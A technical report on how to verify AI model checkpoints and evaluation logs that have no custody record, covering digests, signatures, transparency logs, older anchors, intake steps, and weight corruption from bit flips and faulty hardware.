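# Stored AI model checkpoints and evaluation logs without a reliable custody record: how to check them and what they can support

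## What stored checkpoints and evaluation logs contain, and how they become doubtful

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at one point in training, together with the files needed to run the model. An evaluation log is the stored record of a test, with the model's name, the settings, the prompts, the outputs and the scores. Developers routinely accumulate both, and people return to them months or years later to check a published score or measure something nobody thought of at the time. By then the files have usually moved between machines and people. If nobody recorded those moves, a reader has no direct way of knowing whether the files have changed or whether their names were ever accurate.

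From here on, this report uses one archive as its example. It holds a directory named "step_40000", 500 logged answers to a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), and 1,000 logged runs of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps by calling software tools). No record shows who copied or edited any of it. Nothing in the archive establishes that the directory contains a model after 40,000 training steps, since anyone can type a directory name. Nor does anything establish that this same model produced the answers and the runs, although a reader would naturally assume both.

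### The parts of a checkpoint

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), describes a model as code paired with weights. The pairing matters because identical weights behave differently when the files around them differ.

The weights are large arrays of numbers. Big models spread them over several files, with an index that maps each array to its file. If one of those files comes from a different training step, the model still loads because every array has the right shape, but its combination of weights never existed during training. Changed weights can have no measurable effect on behaviour, reduce the output to nonsense, or do anything in between. Some file formats are also unsafe to open. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, list pickle, an older Python format,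 among these. A pickle file can execute code as it opens, so loading an undocumented checkpoint in this format may do harm or alter the rest of the archive.

The configuration is a short text file that describes the architecture, including the number of layers, their width, and the number of attention heads (parallel units that relate words to one another). Most mistakes in it cause a crash because the arrays no longer fit. But in common designs, an array has the same size whether it is split into 16 heads or 32, and the constant that governs how the model encodes word positions doesn't correspond to any array. If either value is changed, the model loads without an error but computes something different. Meiklejohn and colleagues also cite work on backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) that an attacker can plant by editing only the architecture definition.

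The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, which identifies one row of a table in the weights. With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives the wrong rows and produces gibberish, which is easy to notice. Smaller changes are harder to see. If one version puts a start-of-text marker before every prompt and another leaves it out, scores may shift too little for anyone to suspect the tokenizer.

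The next item is the chat template, a small piece of code that formats a conversation with the markers used in the model's training. Without it, a chat model may continue the user's sentence instead of answering. A template can also insert standing instructions at the start of every conversation. Adding one line there, such as an instruction to refuse certain requests, changes the model's behavior in every test without changing the weight files.

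Some checkpoints also contain the optimizer state, the values that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next. It doesn't affect the model's answers, but it affects what happens if someone resumes training, and it helps in testing a claimed training history. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. For 7 billion weights at 4 bytes per average, these take up 56 gigabytes, compared with 14 for the weights themselves in a 16-bit format, so people short of disk space have a good reason to delete the optimizer state. Training software often saves a step counter with it. The counter can help check a directory name such as "step_40000", because someone who renamed the directory may not have changed the counter.

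### The fields of an evaluation log

A harness is the software that feeds test items to a model, records its outputs and scores them. Inspect, the harness of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a detailed log, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* documents the log's fields. The main fields serve different checks, including re-scoring, which applies a scorer again to the stored outputs, and re-running, which gives the stored prompts to the stored checkpoint again.

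| Field | What Inspect stores | Checks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Model name, any changed service address, any fallback to another model | Testing whether the outputs came from the named model |
| Harness version | Package versions, code commit, a flag for uncommitted changes | Re-scoring and re-running with the same code |
| Test items | Dataset name, item identifiers, whether the harness shuffled them | Finding missing items; searching training data for them |
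| Prompt | Input and message history | Re-running |
| Sampling settings | Generation settings, limits on length, time and turns | Re-running |
| Raw output | The model's text and tool calls | Re-scoring; testing which model wrote it |
| Score | Value, scorer, edit history | Comparison with a fresh score |
| Timestamps | Start and end of the test and of each item | Putting events in order; finding gaps and impossible dates |
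| Counts | Items planned and items completed | Finding missing records |

Several of these fields can contain less information than their names suggest. Inspect's planned total is the number of dataset items times the number of repetitions, so the archive's 500 answers could be 500 questions asked once or 100 questions asked five times. The exact request sent to the model is the best evidence of what the model received, but according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default stores raw requests and responses only for the first few calls per model, plus all errors.

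Dates are even less reliable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for evaluation results and a collection of more than 200,000 of them. The format requires the record's creation time but makes the test time optional. For logs from HELM, another harness, the converter fills in the test time from the earliest model request, or from the record's creation time if it finds no request. An analyst who reads that field as the date of the test could be wrong by years.

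The harness version can change a score substantially. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with one harness and 48.8 with another. They also give a case where two scores differ only because of the denominator. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the formula is e^(L/N), where L is the summed prediction loss and N is a count of units. With the same L, Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 if N counts tokens (the tokenizer's pieces) and 8.79 if N counts words. A reader can't tell which unit was used from a log that contains only "perplexity: 8.79".

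Many stored results lack these fields. Batzner and colleagues averaged over the 31 formats in their collection and found a model name in every record, a temperature (the setting for randomness in the output) in 23%, and the service that ran the model in 27%. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric against a minimal list for a re-run: temperature and maximum output length, plus three more items for agent tests. At least one item was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. The other 3.5% might not reproduce either, because the list omits random seeds and hardware. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic fields and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. The EvalEval Coalition, the network behind both projects,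 asks contributors for a longer list that includes the reasoning budget, the handling of context and the number of attempts.

These figures probably make harness logs look worse than they are. Batzner and colleagues and Reuel and colleagues drew on the same collection, in which about 71% of the runs came through alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, and papers seldom report such settings. A log taken directly from the harness usually contains more, as the table shows, provided no one has altered or replaced it.

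### Custody, and what it does not cover

A chain of custody is a documented sequence of who held an artefact, when, and what they did to it. *Chain of Custody*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, applies the term to evidence from collection through safeguarding to analysis. The record lists each handler, each date and time, and the purpose of each transfer. The example archive has none of this. Custody concerns only handling, and an analyst usually wants to know about several other properties, which can fail independently.

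Integrity means that the artefact has not changed since a stated moment. If a lab sends an auditor its own checkpoint, with a truthful training history and every file present, but one bit flips during the copy, only integrity has failed. When that bit is the last bit of a weight in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the weight changes by less than 1%, so the model almost certainly answers as before and a test of it still measures the right thing. Converting a file to another format can also break integrity in the strict sense without losing any content. UK AISI provides a command that converts a log from text to a binary file about an eighth of the size. The contents survive, but the file's digest, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes, is different.

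An artefact is authentic if it comes from its claimed source. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe uploaders on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, who pass their models off as the work of well-known organisations. They also cite 1,681 leaked access tokens that a stranger could use to upload under another account's name. A log can be inauthentic even if its scores are valid and nobody has altered the file. This happens, for example, when an outside group runs a benchmark properly and logs every setting, and a reseller then presents the log as the developer's own.

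Provenance is the history of how the artefact was made and from what. Chaudhuri and colleagues use the word for the document that records this history, but an undocumented archive also has a history, and the analyst has to recover some of it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a short proposal without measurements so far, lists what such a document should contain for a training run: the data and code with their versions, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, the start and end times, and digests of the output. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention reports from October 2024 that ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with a training run. The official account of a run like that would be wrong even if the checkpoint came from the right company and never changed afterwards.

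A record is complete if it contains everything it is supposed to contain. Suppose 600 of the archive's 1,000 agent runs succeeded, a rate of 60%. If someone removed 200 failed runs before the files reached the archive, the true rate was 600 out of 1,200, or 50%. The archive's rate can be wrong in this way even if every surviving run is intact, authentic and correctly described.

The last property is validity, which means that the record measures what its reader thinks it measures. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from the Pythia models were empty and had scored zero, while the local copies produced text and earned low scores above zero. Batzner and colleagues attribute this to the way the official run served the model. If the server did return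 nothing, the official log accurately and completely records a test that did not measure Pythia's reasoning, and even a perfect chain of custody would not have corrected the zeros.

Evidence for one of these properties is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A digest that matches last year's shows that the file has not changed since then, but a log forged two years ago would also pass that check. A missing custody record does not mean that any of the five properties fails, but the analyst then has to check each one separately, using the files and any outside copies.

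### Five faults

Checkpoints and logs can be damaged by accident when a disk error flips bits, a transfer stops halfway, or software writes the wrong data. Software errors are easy to overlook because people often assume a log stays fixed once the harness has written it. UK AISI's list of fixes for Inspect includes one bug that turned decimal numbers in log headers into text after certain edits and conversions, and another that let logged model inputs and outputs change. An analyst who knows the harness version can look up which bugs applied.

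A mislabelled file is intact but has the wrong name. A checkpoint named "step_40000" might hold step 4,000, or step 40,000 of a different run. Logs have the same problem with model names. Reuel and colleagues found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. Tan and colleagues propose tying every claim about a model to the digest of its files. This removes the dependence on names, but only for claims that were tied to a digest at the time.

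Deliberate changes include honest corrections as well as fraud. Inspect's score-editing function keeps the old value and records the editor's name and reason. UK AISI's documentation also describes how to read a log, change it directly, and write it back. The edit history comes from the editing function, so an empty history shows only that nobody used that function. Deliberate changes to checkpoints range from undeclared fine-tuning (further training on new data) to backdoors, which Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks alone cannot rule out.

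Records go missing when a run crashes, or when someone discards them to save space or because they disliked the result. The surviving files often look normal. UK AISI advises users to confirm that a log's status is "success" before analysing it. This check is sensible but not sufficient, because its recovery tool for crashed tests has an option that counts unfinished items as terminated by the operator. Once every expected item has any outcome, the tool sets the status to "success".

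The fifth fault is contamination, a word with two meanings that call for different checks. In the first, foreign material has entered the artefact, such as another model's answers in the log or a weight file from another run in the checkpoint. This can happen by accident. When Inspect resumes an interrupted test, it reuses the finished answers by matching item numbers. UK AISI warns that automatic numbering does not work for this if someone has shuffled the dataset, and that Inspect's safeguard against shuffling detects only its own shuffle function. After any other shuffle, the answer to one question may be filed under another.

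The other meaning is benchmark contamination, in which the test items or their answers reached the model through its training data or during the test. The score is then too high for what the reader wants to infer from it, even if the log is intact, authentic and complete. Checking for this requires the wording of the questions and either the training data or the model itself. For the 500 answers in the archive, the only candidate model available is whatever "step_40000" contains.

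## What file hashes, signatures and timestamps can show after the fact

Anyone who receives the example archive can compute digests of all its files within minutes and use them to detect changes made after they are computed. To detect earlier changes, the analyst needs an older digest or copy from another source, and finding one matters far more than the choice of cryptographic tool.

### Digests and Merkle trees

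SHA-256, a widely used digest function, computes a 256-bit digest from the entire contents of a file. Software usually prints the digest as 64 characters. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so an analyst can treat matching digests as proof that the files are identical. A mismatch shows that the files differ but not by how much, because flipping a single bit changes about half the bits of the digest, as does substituting an entirely different model.

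A Merkle tree combines the digests of a large checkpoint's many files into one value, called the root. With eight weight files, the analyst hashes each file, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four values. Repeating the pairing gives two values and then the root, which changes if any file changes. To show that file 3 belongs under a published root, a person needs the file and three other values: the digest of file 4, the combined digest of files 1 and 2, and the combined digest of files 5 to 8. Hashing file 3, then joining the result with each of these values in turn and hashing again each time, must reproduce the root. For a tree over a million blocks, 20 such values are enough.

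Meiklejohn and colleagues use a flatter arrangement in their signing software. It cuts large files into chunks, 1 GB each by default, hashes them separately and then hashes the list of results:

H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here H is the digest function, C₁ to Cₙ are the chunks, and ‖ means joining end to end. The result differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, and it changes with the chunk size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that the software also offers a second digest function, BLAKE2. Anyone comparing two digests therefore has to know how each was made, because an intact file will look altered if the methods differ.

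### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A digest alone does not show who computed it. A signer creates a digital signature by combining the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key signed exactly these bytes. To identify the signer, the verifier also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to a particular person or organisation.

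Some tools tag files using a secret that both sides share, instead of signing them with a key pair. This is weaker evidence of a file's source, because anyone who holds the secret can produce a valid tag for any file. If the developer and an auditor both hold the secret, either could have made the tag.

A signature alone doesn't establish when the signer made it, because the signer's own computer supplies the date. For a trusted timestamp, the signer sends only the file's digest to an outside timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The timestamp shows that the file existed by that time, but the file could be much older.

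In an append-only transparency log, new entries can only go at the end. The operator keeps all entries in a Merkle tree and publishes its root. Outsiders can check that each new root still covers everything under the previous one, so the operator can't quietly remove or backdate an entry. The design came from web security, where, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites, led to a public log of all such certificates. A false certificate can still enter the log, but the website's owner can find it there and object.

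A transparency log accepts entries for harmful models as well as good ones. It helps if the developer checks it for signatures that nobody at the company intended to make. It also helps protect against what Google calls a split view, in which one user receives a different version of a model from everyone else.

### Signing and verifying under the OpenSSF specification

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer together and is stored in a separate file, so the model files don't change. Signers can use their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign without storing a long-lived key.

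With Sigstore, signing goes as follows:

1. The software hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file path with its digest.
2. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft.
3. The software creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate service issues a certificate that ties the public key to the developer's account, typically for about ten minutes.
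4. The software signs the manifest with the private key and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
5. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in its Merkle tree. The software stores this proof in the signature file, and the developer never needs the private key again.

The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, so later verification depends on the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that proof of the log entry lets people verify the model long after the certificate expires.

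To verify a model, the user supplies the files, the signature file and the expected signer's identity. The software checks the certificate, the log proof and the signature on the manifest. Then it hashes the files on disk again and compares each hash with the manifest. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the signature is valid only if every component matches. Users who load only some of the files can check just those.

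An analyst checking a signature has to know beforehand whose signature to expect. If "step_40000" came with a valid signature from an unfamiliar e-mail address, it would show that somebody with that account had signed the checkpoint, but not whether that person had trained it. The analyst should also look for files that the manifest doesn't list, because a chat template that someone added later might load automatically while all the listed files still match. CoSAI suggests that model-sharing sites reject uploads with unlisted components.

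A signed statement can cover more than a file's contents. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, how it was made, and its properties, such as a benchmark score. Signing a score ties it to one model digest and one named claimant, who may still be wrong about the score. A signature on the weights alone doesn't cover anything the model later writes. Sharif makes this point about Sigstore, which signs model files at rest, in a draft proposal for an internet standard. A valid signature on the checkpoint therefore wouldn't support the archive's 500 answers and 1,000 agent runs.

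Few models are signed. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF format, reported in 2025 that Google was prototyping model signing. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads by an older method, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models on the site used it. Those counts predate the OpenSSF format, so the share of signed models may have grown.

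Signing has a discouraging record in other software. PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, removed support for one kind of signature in 2023. Few publishers had used it, and outsiders could not verify a significant portion of the existing signatures. Intermediate checkpoints are probably less likely to be signed than released models. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so even its checkpoints from the middle of a training run would have no signature unless the company released them.

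### Why a digest computed today cannot vouch for the past

Suppose a developer saved "step_40000" in March 2024, someone replaced one of its weight files in 2025, and an auditor received and hashed the directory on 7 October 2026. The digest covers the replacement file, so later checks will match. Each match shows only that the directory has not changed since 7 October 2026.

Better cryptography wouldn't reveal the 2025 replacement. If the auditor signed the manifest, obtained a trusted timestamp and entered everything in a public log, readers would know who held these bytes and by what date, but they still couldn't tell that the replacement had happened. A long digest on the first page of an audit report can easily give readers the impression that they could.

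A digest computed late is still useful. The analyst can use it to answer later accusations of having altered the evidence, to catch copying errors, and to compare with any older digest that turns up. A second team can use it to confirm that it is working on the same files.

### Finding an older anchor

An anchor is an earlier digest or copy whose date the analyst has some reason to believe. If the archive's file matches an anchor from May 2024, it has the same bytes as it had then, so any undocumented handling since doesn't matter for the file's integrity. The match can't show whether the file was changed before May 2024 or contained errors when it was first saved, because the anchor would contain the same changes and errors.

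The places to look differ in how easily one person could have changed both the anchor and the archive:

| Possible anchor | What a match shows | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest in a paper, model card or release note | The file has the bytes that the publisher described | The publisher can edit most web pages later |
| Repository history | The file has the bytes recorded in that commit | The owner can rewrite the history; the committer's computer sets the date |
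| Mirror or another user's download | The file has the bytes that the source supplied on the day of that copy | Automatic syncing copies later changes; the mirror may come from the archive itself |
| Backup | The file has the bytes it had on the backup date | The same administrators often control both; the backup may be younger than the fault |
| Signature with a trusted timestamp or log entry | The signer had these bytes by that date | Someone may have stolen the key or the account |

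A checksum file inside the archive is the weakest reference for checking a model. In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) tested a tool that stores a model's digest in a small file beside the model. The tool rejected the model when Dhekne changed only the model, but accepted the pair when Dhekne replaced both the model and its unsigned digest file. A checksum file like this will reveal accidental changes, but not tampering by someone who had write access to the directory and knew to replace the checksum too.

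Repository history is often the most productive place to start, because many repositories record digests even when nobody planned an audit. Git, the usual software for tracking changes to code, has an extension called Git LFS that replaces each large file in the history with a short pointer containing the file's size and SHA-256 digest. An analyst can read these pointers without downloading the weight files. Each commit identifier also depends on the commits before it, so rewriting an old commit changes all later identifiers. Comparing the repository with an old clone held by someone unconnected with the developer would reveal such a rewrite. The clone may also still contain the pointers if the original repository is gone.

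Several matching copies may count as only one piece of evidence. If three mirrors all downloaded the file from the archive in 2025, after the archive's copy had been replaced, their copies will match the archive's and one another. The analyst has to find out where each copy came from and when, because two copies are independent evidence only for the period after they separated.

A hash mismatch may mean only that someone converted the checkpoint to another format or split its arrays over a different number of files. If the analyst has the older copy, not just its hash, the next step is to load both copies without executing any code from them and compare the arrays one by one.

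Evaluation logs are harder than checkpoints to match to a public record, because it is not common to publish their hashes. A published score is a poor substitute for a hash. If a paper reports 71.4% on the benchmark and 357 of the archive's 500 answers are correct, the scores match, but any other set of 500 answers with 357 correct would match too.

### Comparing a sample of blocks

Sometimes a complete reference copy exists but is slow to read, for example on another organisation's server. The analyst can then divide both copies into blocks and compare a random sample. If a fraction f of the blocks differs, one random comparison misses the difference with probability 1 − f, and q independent comparisons all miss it with probability

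(1 − f)^q

If 1,000 of a million blocks differ, f is 0.1%, and the chance of missing every changed block with 3,000 comparisons is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. If only one block differs, the chance of missing it with 3,000 comparisons is 99.7%, and the analyst would have to compare 950,000 distinct blocks to reduce that to 5%.

If a small fraction f of the blocks differs, about 3/f random comparisons leave a 5% chance of missing the difference. Whether sampling makes sense therefore depends on the fault. Fine-tuning all the weights changes almost every block, so a few comparisons will reveal it. If one of 30 equally large weight files comes from another training step, f is about 3.3%, and 90 comparisons leave a 5% chance of a miss. Sampling will nearly always miss a single flipped bit. It will also nearly always miss a line added to a chat template if the analyst samples from all the files together,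 so it is better to compare the small files in full and sample only the weights.

The checker must also choose the blocks at random, and nobody who might have altered the archive should know the selection in advance. Checking the first 3,000 blocks would cover only the beginning of the first file.

### What hashing costs

Most archives can be checked in full rather than sampled, because hashing every file is fast. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed their software on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. Hashing the full 2,276 GB repository of Llama 3.1 405B took 1,941 seconds, or about 32 minutes. Hashing a single 1 TB file took 800 seconds, compared with 4,151 seconds to save it. Signing added at most 0.6 seconds for any model they tried, and verification added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time.

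Their times for smaller models are a less useful guide. Llama 3.1 8B, at 30 GB, took about one second, or more than 28 GB per second, compared with 1.2 GB per second for the 405B repository. The smaller model fitted into memory, where the operating system had kept a copy from an earlier read. An analyst reading an archive from disk for the first time should expect a speed closer to the slower rate, or worse on an ordinary machine. Dhekne measured about 307 MiB per second for a single pass on a Linux system, even with the file already in memory.

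If "step_40000" has 7 billion 16-bit weights, hashing them at Dhekne's rate takes about 43 seconds, or under four minutes with the optimizer state.

Hashing takes long enough to be a burden for organisations that constantly repeat it over thousands of models, but not for an analyst with one archive. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing 10,000 model variants of 50 GB each takes 50 to 100 hours on ordinary processors. It proposes using graphics processors instead and says this cuts minutes to seconds, but it bases that claim on estimates, not timings.

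Sampling is worthwhile when the reference copy has to be downloaded over a slow connection. At 10 MB per second, downloading the whole 405B repository takes about 63 hours, while downloading 3,000 of its million blocks takes 11 minutes. The holder of the reference copy could instead hash it and send the digests, which uses almost no bandwidth, but then the analyst has to trust the holder's calculation.

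### Taking in the archive

The analyst can start a good custody record on the day of receipt, though this won't repair the missing one. The order of the steps matters because some common ways of inspecting a checkpoint can change it.

1. Connect the source so that the computer can't write to it, and make a complete copy. Include hidden files, old signature files and file dates. Do not open anything with machine-learning software yet, since an unsafe weight file can run code when it loads.
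2. Compute the plain SHA-256 digest of every file on the source and on the copy, and compare the two lists. A difference at this point means that the copying failed.
3. Write a manifest with each path, size and digest, and note the program, version and method that produced it. Plain digests of whole files are the most likely to match something in an old release note or repository.
4. Hash the manifest and lodge that one value with somebody else, through a trusted timestamp, a transparency log or simply a message to the other party. Anyone who later edits the manifest would have to explain the difference.
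5. Store the first copy as read-only and never analyse it. Make working copies and check each against the manifest.
6. Log every step with the person, the time, the purpose, the command and the digests of the files that went in and came out.
7. Hash the stored copy again at the end of the work.

For technical purposes, the procedure is meant to let a second analyst start from the same bytes and follow every later conversion. Legal rules on evidence may require more.

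A working copy should be checked immediately before the model loads. Spoczynski and Melara describe the risk that someone alters a model between the check and its use, including while it moves from main memory to the graphics processor. On an isolated machine, a change is more likely to come from a program that rewrites its own input than from an attacker. For example, a test script might save an updated configuration into the working directory on its first run, and every later run would then use a different model setup from the one in the manifest.

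### A signed model that was already faulty

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on a Friday. Over the weekend, an employee with access to the storage alters the weights, and on Monday the release system hashes and signs the altered weights. For years afterward, everyone who downloads the model gets the altered version, and their hash and signature checks succeed.

CoSAI warns about this gap between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. Two signatures would expose the weekend change, because the digests would differ, but not a fault from before Friday. Google, which helped build the signing software, says users can rely on the signatures only if nobody had compromised the training infrastructure. CoSAI adds that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

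A genuine signature can also accompany the wrong version of a model. In one of Dhekne's tests, the verifier accepted an older model and its older, validly authenticated record because the check could not detect that a newer version existed. An analyst who finds a signed model in an archive still has to establish that it is the model in question.

Only a record made during training can cover the time before the signature. One such record is an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the data, base model, settings and software used to make a model. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats. Sharif objects that both only describe a model's lineage, without cryptographic verification, so a false list can look the same as a true one.

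*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental platform designed to prevent this by producing the list itself instead of leaving it to the developer. The platform runs the training job, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting bill of materials, which adds about 0.4 seconds per job. Developers cannot run their own code on it. It supports only certain classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and a poisoned dataset still passes if its format is correct.

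Atlas, a research system from Melara, Spoczynski and a colleague, uses a protected area of an Intel processor and records each training and inference step in a transparency log, according to Vandendriessche and colleagues. A developer could also publish digests of intermediate checkpoints during training, which helps test a claimed training history.

None of these records can be created for an old archive. Some software can produce a bill of materials for a finished model. Vandendriessche and colleagues discuss one such tool, ALOHA, which compiles the list from a model's description on Hugging Face. They point out that it doesn't monitor training and so can't detect substitution or undeclared processing. If the archive contains a bill of materials, the first thing to find out is whether someone made it during the training run or compiled it later from a web page.

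### An unchanged file in changed software

An unchanged file may still behave differently if the software used to run it has changed. Dhekne's Modelstamp, the tool with the digest file mentioned earlier, therefore records the versions of certain software packages when it saves a model, then compares both the digest and the versions before anyone loads the file. Either can change without the other, and a digest check alone detects only changes to the file.

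Dhekne ran 14 prepared tests of Modelstamp in which one software environment saved a model and another checked it. Modelstamp reported when scikit-learn, a common machine-learning package, changed from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, even though the model file was identical, and it reported nothing when six unrelated packages changed. All 14 results matched Dhekne's predictions. Dhekne says such tests show only that the program follows its rules, not how many problems it would catch in practice. They also don't show that any model gave different answers under the new versions.

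Modelstamp would be of little use for the example archive, even if somebody had run it in 2024. It tracks nine packages, but not PyTorch, the framework behind many language models, and it does not record graphics drivers. A clean report would therefore not rule out a tokenizer update that changes a model's scores even though its weights match an old anchor.

The analyst can make a similar comparison by hand if the evaluation log lists its package versions, as logs from Inspect do. Before re-running any of the 500 questions, the analyst should install those versions or at least record every difference. Otherwise a changed score could come from the checkpoint or from the software, and the analyst might wrongly take the matching digest to rule out both.

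## Accidental damage to model weights

Weights can be damaged after they are saved, when a disk fails or a copy stops halfway. They can also be wrong before they are saved, when a processor computes a wrong value and the training software stores it. Engineers call this second kind of fault silent data corruption because the hardware reports no error. A matching digest rules out only damage that occurred after someone computed the digest.

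### Disks, copies and conversions

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *TrainSDC* that storage faults are generally easier to detect than computation faults because storage systems use error-correcting codes. Those codes don't help when a copying program stops early. Some download programs also reserve the full file size at the start, so an interrupted download can leave a file that has the right length but ends in zeros.

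Errors made while converting a checkpoint to another format can be hard to spot. A converter that changes weights from bfloat16 to float16, another common 16-bit format, may turn large values into infinity because float16 can't hold numbers above 65,504. A converter may also skip an array whose name it doesn't recognise, and some loading software then fills the gap with random numbers and prints only a warning. If a converter swaps the rows and columns of a square array, the model still loads normally because the array's shape hasn't changed.

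Most reported failures from damaged files are crashes. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classified 705 failures reported by users of open models and traced 17 to corrupted files. Fifteen of the 17 were crashes and two were wrong behaviour. Users report only the failures they notice, so these counts are of little use for estimating how often damage goes unnoticed.

### One flipped bit

A bfloat16 number consists of one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. With E as the exponent code and F as the fraction code, its size is

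2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

A weight of 2^-6, or 0.015625, is an ordinary size. Its E is 121, or 01111001 in binary, and its F is 0. According to Xia and colleagues, flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0 at the low end, multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The top exponent bit, bit 7, is 0 here, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128, giving 2^122, or about 5 × 10^36. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes F from 0 to 1, which raises the weight by 1/128, or about 0.8%.

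| Bit flipped | 0.015625 becomes |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 5.3 × 10^36 |
| Second to fifth exponent bits | 0.00006 or less |
| Sixth exponent bit | 0.25 |
| Seventh exponent bit | 0.0625 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078 |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0234 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01575 |

Checking the largest value in the array easily finds 5 × 10^36, because no undamaged weight is anywhere near that large. It is practically impossible to find the damaged weight if its value is 0.01575. An array of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries, while the format has only 65,536 bit patterns, so 0.01575 probably occurs thousands of times even without damage.

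A single weight of 5 × 10^36 can ruin a model. In many designs, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, and the next layer first divides that list by the square root of its average square. The square of a number near 10^36 exceeds the largest value that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so the average becomes infinite and the division turns the whole list into zeros. The model then gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its loss is ln 32,000, or about 10.4, while a working model's might be 2. But if the weight is in the input table's row for a rare token, the model fails only on text that contains that token.

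This also gives a rough answer to how few random flips a model can survive. For weights smaller than 2, which covers nearly all of them, the top exponent bit is 0, and a random flip hits that bit one time in 16. The chance that k random flips create at least one gigantic weight is

1 − (15/16)^k

which is 51% for 11 flips and 95% for 47. A few dozen flips among 7 billion weights would therefore probably wreck the model. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite experimental work by Sun and colleagues that points the same way. It found language models less resilient to random bit flips than people had assumed, and larger models no more resilient than small ones. The arithmetic says nothing about flips confined to the fraction bits, and a model can probably absorb a great many of those.

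### Silent data corruption during training

The best-known corruption rates come from an earlier generation of training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), counts 419 unexpected interruptions in that period, so those six were about 1.4% of the total.

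Meta's count of six includes only events that stopped the job. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running a detector inside ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). The detector found 18 incidents, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, and only three of them caused a visible failure. If the model in the example archive took 100,000 GPU-hours to train, the chance of at least one incident at this rate was about 5%. The true rate could be higher because the detector didn't cover every operation, and the rate may differ on other hardware.

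Ma and colleagues measured how faulty hardware affects a model. They obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption and paired each with a healthy one. They fixed the order of all calculations so that healthy servers agreed to the last bit and any difference had to come from the fault. In the first experiment, they corrected the faulty server after each part of each layer so that errors couldn't build up. Three servers made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of the attention outputs wrong on average. In the second, they corrected the weights after every training step and compared the gradients, which determine how a step changes the weights. The error never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

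Finally, they let the errors accumulate. The weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy server, but the training loss stayed nearly identical. When they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on question-answering tasks, most faulty servers changed the answers no more than a different shuffle of the training data did. On one server, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy server. These experiments probably overstate the usual effect on a large run, because each model trained entirely on a faulty server rather than on thousands of mostly healthy ones.

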